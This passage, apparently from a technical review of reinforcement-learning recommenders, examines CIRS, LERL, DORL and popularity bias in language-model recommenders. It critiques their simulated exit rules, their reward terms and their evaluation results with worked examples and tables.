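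Observational data like these can't show how much of this decline is due to boredom, because other things change along with repetition. For example, two users who never tire of anything could have a feed of 30-second videos where one in ten is about dancing. One watches every video to the end and sees 120 an hour, 12 of them about dancing. The other swipes after ten seconds and sees 360 an hour, 36 of them about dancing. When researchers pool the two users' data, 12 dancing videos an hour goes with a watching ratio of 1, and 36 goes with a ratio of 0.33. The second user also has a shorter gap between dancing videos, under two minutes instead of five. Satisfaction therefore appears to fall with repetition, although neither user minds it.

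Interest in a topic may fall for reasons other than repetition. Someone deep into a long session has seen more of everything and may be tired of the app rather than the topic. The recommender may also show its best dancing videos first, so the twentieth is worse than the earlier ones.

Recommenders show more dancing videos to people who like dancing, which should make the watching ratio rise with the count. The ratio fell anyway, so the true effect of repetition could be larger than the measured one. The CIRS paper treats its hypothesis as proved and notes that even the smallest group had 31,277 views. Groups of that size make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't control for swiping speed or tiredness. To isolate boredom, researchers would have to vary repetition at random, or at least compare the same user at the same swiping speed.

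### The boredom term

CIRS separates two things that an ordinary click predictor lumps together. One is intrinsic interest, y, which is how much the user would like a video if nothing similar had come before it. The other is satiation, which the paper calls the overexposure effect, e. Satisfaction is

$$r = \frac{y}{1 + e}$$

so with no overexposure, satisfaction equals interest, and at e = 1 it is half of that. A standard prediction network called DeepFM supplies y. For user u and video i at time t, the overexposure is a sum over every video l that the user has already seen in the session:

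$$e = \alpha_u \beta_i \sum_{l} \exp\left(-\frac{t - t_l}{\tau} \times \text{dist}(i, l)\right)$$

Here α is how easily this user gets bored, β is how much repetition reduces this video's appeal, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. Each earlier video contributes more if it is recent and similar to this one.

Suppose y is 0.8 and α, β and τ are all 1. The user has seen three videos:

| Earlier video | Distance from the new one | Steps ago | Contribution to e |
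|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | exp(0) = 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | exp(−4) = 0.02 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | exp(−1) = 0.37 |

The sum is about 1.39, so satisfaction is 0.8/2.39, or about 0.34. Nearly three quarters of the overexposure comes from the first video, although it is the oldest of the three.

The formula multiplies elapsed time by distance, so at distance 0 the time decay disappears. The first video would contribute exactly 1 whether the user saw it three steps ago or three hundred. But the team's log analysis found that satisfaction recovered as the gap between similar videos grew. Adding the two terms would fix this. With exp(−(elapsed time/τ + distance)), the first video would contribute about 0.05.

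This case isn't rare on the Kuaishou data, where the distance between two videos is the number of tags on which they differ, so any two videos with identical tags are at distance 0. The measure is also crude because it ignores the tags that two videos share. A video tagged sports and gaming is at distance 2 from one tagged sports and food, the same distance as between a video tagged only gaming and one tagged only food.

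### Training the policy

First, the user model learns y, α and β from recorded views. The agent then recommends videos to the user model, one at a time, and receives the predicted satisfaction as its reward. This prediction is "counterfactual" because it estimates how a user would respond to a sequence of videos that is not in the log. Finally, the researchers test the trained policy in a separate environment.

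The agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes a recommendation more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. PPO also limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, so a few lucky or unlucky sessions don't disrupt the policy.

CIRS multiplies e by 10 throughout the second stage, planning, so the agent's reward includes a stronger boredom effect than the one the model learned. In the worked case, this would raise e to 13.9 and lower satisfaction to 0.05.

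The multiplier matters because the learned effect was small. In the paper's plots for the Kuaishou data, α stays below about 0.05 and β below about 0.08, so their product is at most about 0.004. Even multiplied by 10, one earlier video with identical tags adds only about 0.04 to e, so it takes about 25 such videos to halve satisfaction, compared with 250 without the multiplier. The size of these estimates may depend on the training settings, but they don't suggest strong boredom in the logs. α was higher for more active users, and β was higher for more popular videos. The researchers interpreted this as active users having already seen a lot of similar content.

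### KuaiEnv: recorded ratings and a written exit rule

Gaps in ordinary logs are as much of a problem for testing an agent as for training one. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) selected 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos, found which user-video pairs were missing, and inserted those videos into the users' feeds over 15 days. The resulting table is 99.6% full, which largely removes the problem for this group of users. Most of the remaining gaps are videos from accounts that a user had blocked.

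A full table makes comparisons between recommenders more reliable. When Gao and colleagues hid parts of it and re-ran a comparison of conversational recommenders, the ranking of the methods changed depending on how much they hid and which parts. Estimating the hidden values only partly fixed this.

The CIRS paper introduces KuaiEnv, a test environment built from the table. When the agent recommends a video, KuaiEnv returns the user's recorded watching ratio for it as the reward. A ratio of 1 means one full viewing, and *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) treats values above 2 as replays, so rewards can exceed 1. This presumably favours very short clips, which are easy to watch twice. The user model is trained on a larger, sparser table of 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, with 16.3% of the cells filled and none of the test pairs included.

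But the table holds only one response per user-video pair, from one moment in one feed, and KuaiEnv treats it as a fixed preference. If repetition reduces watching, some of the recorded ratios already include that reduction. More importantly, the table doesn't show what users do after a run of similar recommendations, so the researchers added an exit rule. It ends the session if enough of the last N recommendations share a tag with the new one. In the main test, N and the threshold were both 1. The paper says that "more than" the threshold number must overlap, which is impossible when N is 1, so the rule presumably applies at a single overlap. The session then ends as soon as two consecutive videos share a tag, or after 100 videos.

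Under this rule, two sports videos in a row end the session, but an agent can alternate between sports and food for 100 steps, the same loophole as in SMORL's diversity reward. The tests measured session length, satisfaction per step and total satisfaction, but not coverage, entropy or any other measure of how many topics a user saw. A long session in KuaiEnv therefore shows only that neighbouring videos differed.

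### What CIRS achieved, and with which users

In KuaiEnv, CIRS reached the highest total satisfaction of all the methods. Both CIRS and a version of the same agent without the boredom term learned to keep sessions going for the full 100 steps after about 160 rounds of training. CIRS pulled ahead only at around round 180, because its satisfaction per step improved.

So the boredom term was not needed to produce varied sequences. The agent trained without it had no reward for variety and no explicit penalty for repetition, but it still learned not to repeat tags, presumably because it lost reward during training when simulated users left early. Planning had the same effect in the much smaller toy example, except that here an agent that drives a user away by repeating tags loses all the reward that would have followed.

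Most of the other methods chose videos by predicted interest, with some randomness added, and their users left quickly. The trade-off between satisfaction and session length was clearest in UCB, a bandit method. At first it had the longest sessions of these simpler methods, but it explored less over time and settled on a few videos. By the end it had the highest satisfaction per step and the shortest sessions.

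The experiments omit an obvious baseline, a greedy recommender that picks the video with the highest predicted interest among those that share no tag with the previous one. It would never trigger the exit rule, so it would reach 100 steps without planning, but the experiments don't show how much satisfaction per step it would lose. They therefore show that an agent can learn the exit rule by planning, but not that planning is the best way to deal with it.

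The team also cut the maximum session length from 100 steps to 30, since real users have limited time. CIRS still beat the version without the boredom term in KuaiEnv, and satisfaction per step was higher than with 100 steps.

Lengthening the window made the simulated users more sensitive to repetition. CIRS did best when the window was short. At a window of four it was no better than the other methods, and at five both reinforcement learning agents did worse than DeepFM, the predictor whose estimates they had trained on. The paper attributes this to very picky users leaving before the agent can explore. This is plausible, but a policy that satisfies such users should exist, and the agents did not find it. With a window of five, an agent could rotate through six groups of videos with no tags in common, and 31 tags should leave room for that.

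The second test environment, VirtualTaobao, had a different problem. It simulates shoppers on the Chinese site Taobao and represents every item as a point in a 27-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The exit rule ends a session if a new item is closer than a set distance to any of the last five. CIRS again came first in the main test, where that distance was 3.0. But two random points in this cube are typically only about 2.1 apart, so the rule is a poor model of boredom because it treats even random recommendations as monotonous, and a recommender that picks at random will lose almost every shopper at the second item.

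CIRS also lost its advantage in VirtualTaobao once the distance reached 4.0. At 5.0, every session must end by the third item, whatever the agent does. The squared distances between any three points in the cube add up to at most 54, but for three points that are all at least 5 apart they would add up to at least 75. CIRS's failure with the most sensitive users is a real weakness in KuaiEnv, but at that extreme in VirtualTaobao, any agent had little room to gain an advantage.

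### LERL: a language model picks the categories

CIRS has to learn from rewards alone that moving between topics is useful. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Peng and Wang (2026) gave that part of the task to a language model. They argue that long-range planning over individual items is hard to learn because each user has responded to only a tiny fraction of the catalogue. A language model has general knowledge about topics but is bad at choosing among thousands of specific videos.

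LERL therefore makes each decision in two stages. In the first, the language model Llama-3-8B picks a set of categories for the next list, based on which categories the user has seen and how the user responded. Its prompt also contains three "reflections" on earlier sessions with other users. The language model writes a reflection at the end of each session from the categories shown, the rewards, the session length and the total reward. LERL keeps a pool of 200 reflections and favours those from sessions with a high total reward. This lets LERL learn to plan from experience without changing the language model.

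In the second stage, a policy trained by PPO turns the user's history into a vector that describes an ideal next item. It scores every video by how well it matches this vector, multiplies the score by the number of chosen categories the video belongs to, and shows the top six. A video in none of the chosen categories is excluded by a score of zero, while a video in two of them has its score doubled, which favours videos with several tags. An excluded video would still rank above a permitted one with a negative match score.

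Xia and colleagues ran their tests in *KuaiSim* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a simulator from researchers at Kuaishou and City University of Hong Kong. It uses a network trained on logs to predict how users respond to a list of videos, so its clicks are predictions, unlike the recorded responses in KuaiEnv. Clicks are predicted even in LERL's tests on KuaiRec data, which used the larger, sparser table.

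LERL's main competitor was DNaIR, which Shi, Liu and colleagues presented in *Relieving Popularity Bias in Interactive Recommendation* (2024). DNaIR follows the same general approach as SMORL, with a reward that combines signals of similarity, diversity and quality. The table compares LERL and DNaIR with plain PPO and with TD3, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Data | Method | Steps per session | Reward per step | Reward per session |
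|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | TD3 | 11.71 | 0.581 | 6.73 |
| KuaiRand | PPO | 14.35 | 0.593 | 8.31 |
| KuaiRand | DNaIR | 13.50 | 0.720 | 9.82 |
| KuaiRand | LERL | 17.24 | 0.719 | 12.28 |
| KuaiRec | TD3 | 11.04 | 0.800 | 8.77 |
| KuaiRec | PPO | 11.91 | 0.676 | 7.97 |
| KuaiRec | DNaIR | 13.11 | 0.710 | 9.24 |
| KuaiRec | LERL | 16.40 | 0.637 | 10.51 |

On KuaiRand, LERL's total reward per session was 25% higher than DNaIR's. Its reward per step was the same, so the whole gain came from longer sessions. On KuaiRec, LERL gave up some immediate relevance, with a reward per step 10% lower than DNaIR's, but its sessions were long enough to make the total reward per session 14% higher.

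Sessions last longer when the agent avoids repeating categories, because users start with an allowance of 20 steps and lose one extra step whenever two lists in a row contain the same category. If each step also uses one unit of the allowance, an agent that repeats a category every time gets exactly 11 steps, because the first step uses one unit and each later step uses two. HAC, another baseline, scored 11.000 on KuaiRec with no variation, which matches this calculation.

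Session length in this test is therefore an indirect count of repeats. DNaIR's 13.5 steps on KuaiRand correspond to about seven repeats in 12 or 13 transitions between lists, and LERL's 17.2 steps to about three in 16. LERL was much better at avoiding consecutive repeats. Xia and colleagues show one example, three consecutive lists for a single KuaiRec user, in which LERL repeated no category and PPO repeated many.

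The arithmetic may also explain why plain PPO did so well in KuaiEnv and so much worse here. In KuaiEnv a repeat ends the session, so its effect is easy to detect. Here a repeat removes one step from the end of the session. Suppose a repeat at step 5 makes the session end after step 15 instead of step 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, which two of the baselines used, the lost reward of about 0.7 amounts to 0.7 × 0.9¹¹, or 0.22, at the time of the repeat. An agent has to detect that small loss among noisy clicks, while a planner that reads a summary of the session, including its length, has an easier task.

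Removing the language model's category choices substantially reduced session length and total reward, and removing only the reflections made all three measures worse. These tests show that the first stage helps, but not that it needs a language model. The natural comparison would be a simple program that excludes the categories in the previous list, but Xia and colleagues did not include one. They also discuss CIRS but did not include it in the comparison.

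They conclude from DNaIR's smaller gains that hand-designed diversity rewards are ineffective over long horizons, which seems too strong. Shi and colleagues designed DNaIR to relieve popularity bias, and an agent can show many unpopular videos while still repeating categories. A bonus for avoiding consecutive repeats of a category might have done much better.

### Does variety win by construction?

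The obvious objection to both studies is that they are circular. The researchers assume that users leave when categories repeat, train agents on simulated users who do, and find that agents that avoid repeating categories keep users longer. If they had assumed instead that users leave whenever the topic changes, the same training would have produced agents that keep users longer by recommending a narrow range of topics, and the results would have suggested that variety drives people away.

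If every KuaiRec session lasted exactly 11 steps, the rewards per step in the table would give TD3 a total of about 8.8, DNaIR 7.8, PPO 7.4 and LERL 7.0, so LERL would drop from first place to last among the four. On KuaiRand, it would tie with DNaIR for first. These totals assume that the agents' behaviour stays the same, although agents trained on fixed-length sessions would behave differently. They still show that LERL's lead comes entirely from the rule linking repetition to leaving.

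KuaiSim's original exit rule does not link leaving to repetition. Simulated users start with a stock of patience and lose it faster when the recommendations are unsatisfying. Under that rule, Zhao and colleagues found that HAC had the longest sessions and the highest total reward on KuaiRand, while TD3 came third of five. In LERL's tests on the same data, HAC earned less reward than PPO and DDPG, and TD3 came last. The two studies differ in other settings too, so the exit rule may not account for the whole change, but it is risky to assume that either ranking would hold under different settings.

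Even the original simulator's click model subtracts a penalty for similarity between items in the same list, which Zhao and colleagues included to represent users' demand for diversity. Varied lists therefore get more simulated clicks partly because of this design choice.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* replaced KuaiSim's exit rule with another that ignores repetition. The simulated user's patience falls slowly if at least one item gets a positive response, and faster if none does. The study's method adjusts how many items it offers according to how many look promising. On KuaiRand, one version of it showed between 1.5 and 4.6 times as many distinct items as the best baseline. Its sessions were the longest, or tied for the longest, in six of ten settings, and within 0.4 steps of the longest in the other four. Wider exposure therefore made little difference to session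 length when the exit rule did not reward variety directly. This is consistent with the large gains in CIRS and LERL coming from their exit rules, but the evidence comes from only one method, and its measure counts distinct items across all users, not topics for one user.

The same study reports that simulated clicks varied little from user to user, while simulated likes depended more on individual taste. LERL's reward was clicks. If all simulated users click on much the same things, moving one to an unfamiliar category loses few clicks, and such a simulation would understate how many clicks are lost by adding variety.

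The defence against the charge of circularity is that the exit rules are not arbitrary. The CIRS team wrote theirs because of the Kuaishou logs, and other evidence points in the same direction:

- The same group found a similar decline with repetition in earlier work, which led to DORL, the subject of the next section.
- *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) describes a model called FRec that takes account of short-term fatigue with similar videos. It predicted choices better than its competitors where fatigue played a large part in them.
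- *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) used large-scale viewing data and identified content similarity as a primary driver of fatigue.
- In interviews for *Understanding users negative emotions and continuous usage intention in short video platforms* (2024), people complained that the apps repeated themselves too much and became boring.

None of this evidence is experimental, and people's complaints may not match their behaviour. But together it makes it quite likely that users get somewhat bored with repetition, and much less likely that they leave when the topic changes, so the direction of the assumption is reasonable.

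The logs give less support for the size of the effect in KuaiEnv. They showed people watching a somewhat smaller part of each video, but the CIRS study did not measure whether people closed the app, and a user who swipes past one dancing video may still enjoy the next. The logs also contain evidence against a rule as harsh as KuaiEnv's. The group that watched 50 same-tag videos in one hour had 31,277 views. Those people almost certainly saw two such videos in a row, which would have made a KuaiEnv user leave, but they were still watching.

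LERL's rule is milder, but its penalty of one step per repeat is also an assumption. Researchers could instead estimate from logs how much each repeated category raises the chance that a user leaves, and build that probability into the simulator. The swiping-speed problem would remain, but the strength of the effect would come from data. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025), which uses a simulator of the same type, calls a more realistic user environment an open question. Later sections cover retention data and tests outside such simulators, which address that question more directly.

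It is also unclear whether longer sessions are better for users. Xia and colleagues treat session length and total clicks as measures of long-term satisfaction. The study of short-video addiction, which used its own simulator, found that more diverse recommendations helped reduce compulsive viewing. If variety keeps people in the app longer, as CIRS and LERL assume, it is hard to see how it would also curb addiction, unless it also changes the way people watch. Some of the people interviewed about repetitive feeds also wanted the apps to help adults stop watching, so they might not see an increase in simulated session length from 13 steps to 17 as an improvement.

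## DORL: how cautious offline learning concentrates exposure

CIRS and LERL trained their agents on simulated users, whose accuracy depends on the logs used to build them. If a log contains few responses to an item, the user model's prediction for that item is unreliable, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to pick items whose predictions are too high. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded logs without trying actions on live users, usually deals with this by discouraging the agent from choosing anything the logs cover poorly. In a recommender, this favours items the logging policy already showed often.

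DORL (debiased model-based offline reinforcement learning) is designed to keep an agent cautious without narrowing exposure. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a more cautious agent concentrated more on popular categories, and that an extra reward term reduced this concentration. Their evidence for the problem is stronger than their evidence for the solution, because DORL's largest gains came in a test environment that ends a session when categories repeat.

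### Why agents overrate rarely shown items

Suppose a log contains ten records for each of 100 items, and each item has a true click rate of 50%. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one item has nine or ten recorded clicks by luck. An item with the same true rate and 1,000 records has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a recorded rate of 55% or higher. An agent that relies on recorded click rates will probably choose an item whose rate is high by luck.

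An agent with live users would soon discover that it had overrated an item, because they would click on it less than predicted, but an offline agent never gets this feedback. The error also spreads to other estimates. Q-learning updates each estimate towards the highest estimated value available in the next state, so one overrated item raises the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

In *EasyRL4Rec*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed this problem with film ratings from MovieLens. They trained the same agent on several user models, which had been trained with different numbers of negative samples (typically items a user never interacted with, treated as dislikes). The model trained without negative samples had the smallest prediction error, but an agent trained on it had high estimated rewards and low actual ones. A user model can therefore look accurate and still give an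 agent misleading rewards, presumably because the agent learns to choose the items on which the model is wrong.

### Two items under a cautious reward

A common cure is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward. MOPO, a general method for offline reinforcement learning that DORL builds on, uses

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, p(s,a)$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward, p is larger where the prediction is less certain, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

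Take two items that users click on half the time, one with 1,000 records and one with 10, and suppose the model predicts both click rates correctly. A simple choice for p is the standard error of the click rate, √(0.5 × 0.5/n):

| Times in the log | Predicted reward | Penalty | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.484 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.184 |

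Without the penalty, the two items tie, but with it the familiar item scores much higher. At λ = 1, the familiar item would score higher even if the rare item had a higher click rate of 0.6, because the rare item's penalized reward would be only about 0.445.

If the platform shows the familiar item another 1,000 times, that item's penalty falls to 0.011, while the rare item's stays at 0.158. The wider gap slightly further discourages the next agent trained on the logs from recommending the rare item. This is the Matthew effect, in which items or categories that were popular in past data gain still more exposure. Live exploration (covered in a later section) would break the cycle by collecting the missing data.

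Gao and colleagues used a penalty that is less closely tied to rarity than the one in this example. They trained several reward models, each predicting both a reward and a variance, and based the penalty on the largest variance. A video that half the audience loves and half skips could also have a high variance, even if it appears often in the log.

They therefore tested the effect on exposure directly by increasing λ for MOPO on the KuaiRec data. They measured majority category domination (MCD), the share of recommended items that belong to the most popular categories in the training data. These categories together cover 80% of the items, and in KuaiRec they are 12 of the 31. As λ rose and the agent became more cautious, it got better at picking videos people would watch and earned more reward per step, but MCD also rose.

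### Repetition and coming back the next day

Gao and colleagues looked at two large logs to find out whether concentration matters to users. KuaiRand-27K contains 322 million interactions between 27,285 Kuaishou users and 32 million videos over one month in 2022. LFM-1b contains about 1.09 billion plays by 120,322 Last.fm users in 2013 and 2014.

A user's daily repeat rate is the number of views or plays divided by the number of distinct categories or artists. Someone who watches 20 videos from three categories in a day has a repeat rate of 6.67. The DORL paper also calculated a rate for individual videos and songs, then compared these rates with the probability that the user returned the next day.

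Differences in how active users are could distort this comparison. Kuaishou's log has only 62 categories, so people who watch more almost inevitably have higher repeat rates, and they are also more likely to return. Gao and colleagues therefore compared users only with others who had a similar number of views or plays per day. In nearly all of these groups, in both the video and the music data, users with higher repeat rates were less likely to return.

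This is more relevant to long-term satisfaction than the fall in watching ratio behind CIRS, because it measures whether people come back. But it is still a correlation, and several confounders remain:

- Visiting habits: one person might watch 100 videos over five short visits and see 25 categories, while another watches 100 in a single sitting and sees ten. Their repeat rates are 4 and 10. The first person may be more likely to return simply because opening the app is a habit.
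- Experience with the app: the recommender knows little about new users, which may affect how varied their feed is, and new users may also be more likely to give up.
- Personal taste: people with a single narrow interest may be less attached to the app, whatever it shows them.
- Choice: a music log includes songs that listeners picked themselves, so someone who plays one album all day has a high repeat rate without any recommender being involved.

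One bias probably has the opposite effect, hiding part of any harm from repetition, because the slightly more active users within a group should have both higher repeat rates and higher return rates.

The repeat rate also measures something different from the Matthew effect. A person who sees only beekeeping videos has a very high repeat rate, even though beekeeping is not a dominant category. A feed that rotates through the 12 most popular categories has an MCD of 100% but little repetition. The retention data are therefore evidence against repetitive feeds, and only indirectly against feeds of popular categories.

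### From the mismatch to the entropy term

DORL's derivation compares two MDPs, the real one and one estimated from logs. For each state and action, the mismatch G is the difference between the two MDPs in the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The average of G over the situations a policy encounters equals the gap between the policy's return in the estimated MDP and its return in the real one.

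If λp is at least as large as G everywhere, MOPO guarantees that the learned policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times that other policy's average penalty. This guarantee is useful when the best policy shows well-recorded items, but it is weak when that policy shows rare ones, because its average penalty is then large.

Gao and colleagues then split the mismatch in two:

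$$|G| \le d_1 + \gamma\, d_V$$

Here d₁ is the error in the immediate reward, and d_V is the error this causes in the value of the next state. The DORL paper argues that MOPO's penalty on uncertainty deals with d₁ but increases d_V, because an agent that narrows its recommendations reduces satisfaction later.

Ideally, both errors would vanish if the logging policy had shown all items equally often and collected enough data. DORL therefore measures how far the logging policy was from doing so in each state:

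$$P_E = H(\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid s)) - \log |A|$$

H is the entropy of the logging policy's choices in state s, and |A| is the number of items. P_E is 0 if the logging policy chose evenly among all items and negative otherwise. The full reward subtracts the uncertainty penalty, P_U, and adds the entropy term:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E$$

This last step rests on intuition, since Gao and colleagues do not prove that the new term keeps the penalty above the mismatch.

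Suppose there are only four videos. After a cooking clip, the logging policy showed all four equally often, so the entropy is 2 bits and P_E is 0. After a football clip, it showed one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, so the entropy is 0.24 bits and P_E is −1.76. If the two clips have the same predicted reward, DORL prefers the cooking clip because the logged recommendations that followed it were more varied.

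The entropy term depends on the agent's current state, not on the item it shows next, so it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't change a greedy agent's choice. The cooking clip's advantage appears only at the next step, where it is worth 1.76λ₂γ. DORL's extra variety therefore depends entirely on planning, whereas a bonus like SMORL's can work even when γ is 0.

To estimate the entropy, DORL takes the last few items the user saw, finds every place in the logs where the same items appear together in any order, and counts what came next. It adds up the results for patterns of different lengths. Long patterns rarely have matches, because KuaiRec's 10,728 training videos form about 206 billion possible sets of three and the log has only 12.5 million interactions. Single items therefore probably provide most of the usable information.

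### Results in two video environments

The tests used KuaiRec's nearly complete table of watching ratios and KuaiRand-Pure, for which Kuaishou inserted 1.2 million randomly chosen videos into people's feeds. The reward was the watching ratio in KuaiRec and a click in KuaiRand-Pure. A session ended when a new video shared a category with any of the previous four, or after 30 videos.

Gao and colleagues compared DORL with nine other methods. The table shows the four that train an agent on a user model. MBPO has no penalty, IPS gives more weight to underrepresented records, and MOPO penalizes uncertainty. The figures are averages over 200 rounds of training.

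| Data | Method | Reward per session | Reward per step | Steps | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | MBPO | 12.04 | 0.770 | 15.6 | 0.362 |
| KuaiRec | IPS | 12.83 | 0.767 | 16.7 | 0.215 |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.43 | 0.892 | 12.8 | 0.479 |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.49 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |
| KuaiRand | MBPO | 10.93 | 0.431 | 25.3 | 0.306 |
| KuaiRand | IPS | 3.63 | 0.216 | 16.8 | 0.201 |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.93 | 0.437 | 25.0 | 0.343 |
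| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.85 | 0.428 | 27.6 | 0.296 |

On KuaiRec, DORL earned 79% more reward per session than MOPO, although it earned 14% less per step. On KuaiRand, its lead was only 8%, about the size of the variation between rounds.

DORL's recommendations were less concentrated on popular categories (lower MCD) than MOPO's in both environments. But they were slightly more concentrated on KuaiRec than those of MBPO, which doesn't use MOPO's penalty, and IPS had a lower MCD than DORL in both environments. DORL's entropy term seems to undo the narrowing that MOPO's penalty causes, but not to broaden recommendations much beyond that.

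The remaining six methods did far worse. BCQ is extremely cautious and learns only from records it can treat as reliable. On KuaiRand, 99.8% of its recommendations came from popular categories, and its sessions lasted two steps.

Increasing the entropy weight λ₂ made DORL's sessions longer and lowered MCD. The best weight was 0.05 on KuaiRand and 5 on KuaiRec. DORL scales entropy to a maximum of 1, so at λ₂ = 5, an entropy difference of 0.2 between two states changes the reward by 1, which is more than the average watching ratio of 0.77. On KuaiRec, the entropy term could therefore easily outweigh a video's predicted appeal.

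### How far the exit rule shapes these results

The exit rule favors varied recommendations by design, as it did for CIRS and LERL, and here it also affected training and tuning. Gao and colleagues used it to split the logs into sessions for the methods that learn directly from logs. They also tuned the penalty weights for performance in the test environments, so the large entropy weight for KuaiRec partly reflects the rule.

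DORL's advantage depends on how little repetition the simulated users tolerate. When the rule counted only the previous video, other agents trained on user models beat DORL, but DORL came first when the window was longer than three videos.

In *ROLeR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran the same methods on two other datasets, Coat's clothing ratings and Yahoo's music ratings. Items in these datasets share categories less often, so every method reached the 30-step limit without triggering the exit rule. DORL scored 71.4 on Coat against MOPO's 71.2, and 66.4 on Yahoo against 65.5. UCB, a bandit that does not plan, beat DORL on both.

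There is some evidence, however, that favouring well-explored states improves the choice of items even when nobody leaves early. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) kept DORL's entropy term and added a version that draws items at random from the whole session instead of using only the latest ones. In an ablation on Coat, removing both terms reduced the total reward from 78.2 to 74.2, although sessions always lasted 30 steps.

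Yu and colleagues also found that DORL did not consistently beat A2C, a standard agent of the kind DORL uses, when A2C was trained on a user model without the penalties. A2C earned more reward on KuaiRec (25.2 against 22.5) and on Coat, while DORL earned more on MovieLens. Yu and colleagues averaged results over only the last quarter of training, which may partly explain why they differ from the earlier results.

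Their coverage figures give more reason to doubt that DORL widens exposure. They define coverage as the share of possible states and actions that a policy explores, which is not quite the share of items shown. On KuaiRec, coverage was 0.21% for DORL and 0.20% for A2C. DORL did choose less popular items, but apparently not many different ones. Another agent, with an explicit bonus for exploration, had 13 times DORL's coverage and earned 7% less reward.

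Low concentration may not be the right target. In the ROLeR experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on the true rewards of the test environment, as an upper bound. On KuaiRec, it earned a reward of 36.7 per session, far more than DORL, with shorter sessions and an MCD of 0.559 against DORL's 0.379. Popular categories can be popular because people like them. Accordingly, in *DARLR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) treat the goal as keeping MCD within a reasonable range rather than minimizing it.

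Better reward predictions also helped more than the entropy term alone. ROLeR keeps that term but estimates each reward from the recorded responses of similar users. Its total reward per session on KuaiRec was 33.2, 62% higher than DORL's, and its sessions were almost the same length.

### Popularity bias in language-model recommenders

Newer recommenders use a language model to generate the next item, often with a second stage of training on rewards or preferences. Logs can skew that stage too, even when it has no penalty for uncertainty.

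*SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another without a separate reward model. If the preferred items come from the log and the rejected ones are random, the ideal model multiplies each item's original probability by its popularity raised to the power 1/β, where β limits how far training can move the model. With β = 0.1, doubling an item's popularity increases this multiplier by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A model trained without user histories recommended almost nothing outside the most popular fifth of the items. SPRec uses the model's own previous recommendations as the rejected items, which lowers the probability of items it recommends too often.

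In May 2026, *Echoes in Filter Bubble* still listed how popularity bias arises in reinforcement learning as an open question. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) identified one cause in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a language model on Amazon shopping data, using a conventional recommender's scores as the reward, and counted how many different items it ranked first for at least one user. In the beauty category, the language model ranked 837 different products first, compared with 3,407 when the conventional recommender ranked items directly.

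Each score has a part that is the same for everyone, the item's average score across users, and a part specific to the user. Suppose a shampoo averages 5 and scores 5.5 for one user, while a beard oil averages 2 and scores 4 for the same user. The raw reward favours the shampoo. With the averages removed, the beard oil wins by 2 to 0.5. Li and colleagues trained separate models on each part:

| Reward | Beauty: items ranked first | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: items ranked first | Sports: hit rate |
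|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 0.085 | 840 | 0.047 |
| Full score | 837 | 0.084 | 169 | 0.042 |
| Item average only | 32 | 0.032 | 15 | 0.031 |
| Score minus item average | 1,830 | 0.081 | 699 | 0.043 |
| Same, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 0.082 | 1,652 | 0.046 |

Random rewards left the number of items almost unchanged, so the narrowing came from the scores rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Using the full score barely reduced overall accuracy on beauty products, so the problem would be easy to miss. The agent receives a reward for each generated item, not for a session, so these results concern skewed rewards and do not test planning.

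Designers can also ignore a reward where it is unreliable. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model trained on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com could score popular distractors above the rarer item a customer chose. On average, its scores improved the correct item's position among 50 candidates by only half a place. The improvement was 23 places in the 12% of cases where the language model performed poorly and the reward model clearly identified the right item. The system uses the reward only in such cases and otherwise imitates recorded choices. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this does not push the agent away from rare items. In a live test, the system raised effective item page views by 0.43%.

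Training a recommender to copy another model's predictions can concentrate exposure even more. In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a recommender trained this way on the wholesale site 1688 favoured popular items more than one trained by reinforcement learning. It learned from a teacher's feedback on the items it generated, so it got little feedback on rare ones. They added a second teacher that specializes in less popular items, and included those items in training even when the recommender did not generate them. Sales rose by 3.4% in a 15-day live test, though this does not show that individual customers saw a wider range of products.

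## Tests of whether planning ahead beats greedy recommendation

DORL's extra variety depended entirely on planning, and the agents in the CIRS tests also learned to avoid repeats by planning ahead. But there is little reason to build an agent that plans, or to expect wider exposure from it, if it does no better than a greedy one. The CIRS and LERL tests cannot show whether planning is better, because their designers wrote exit rules that favored it.

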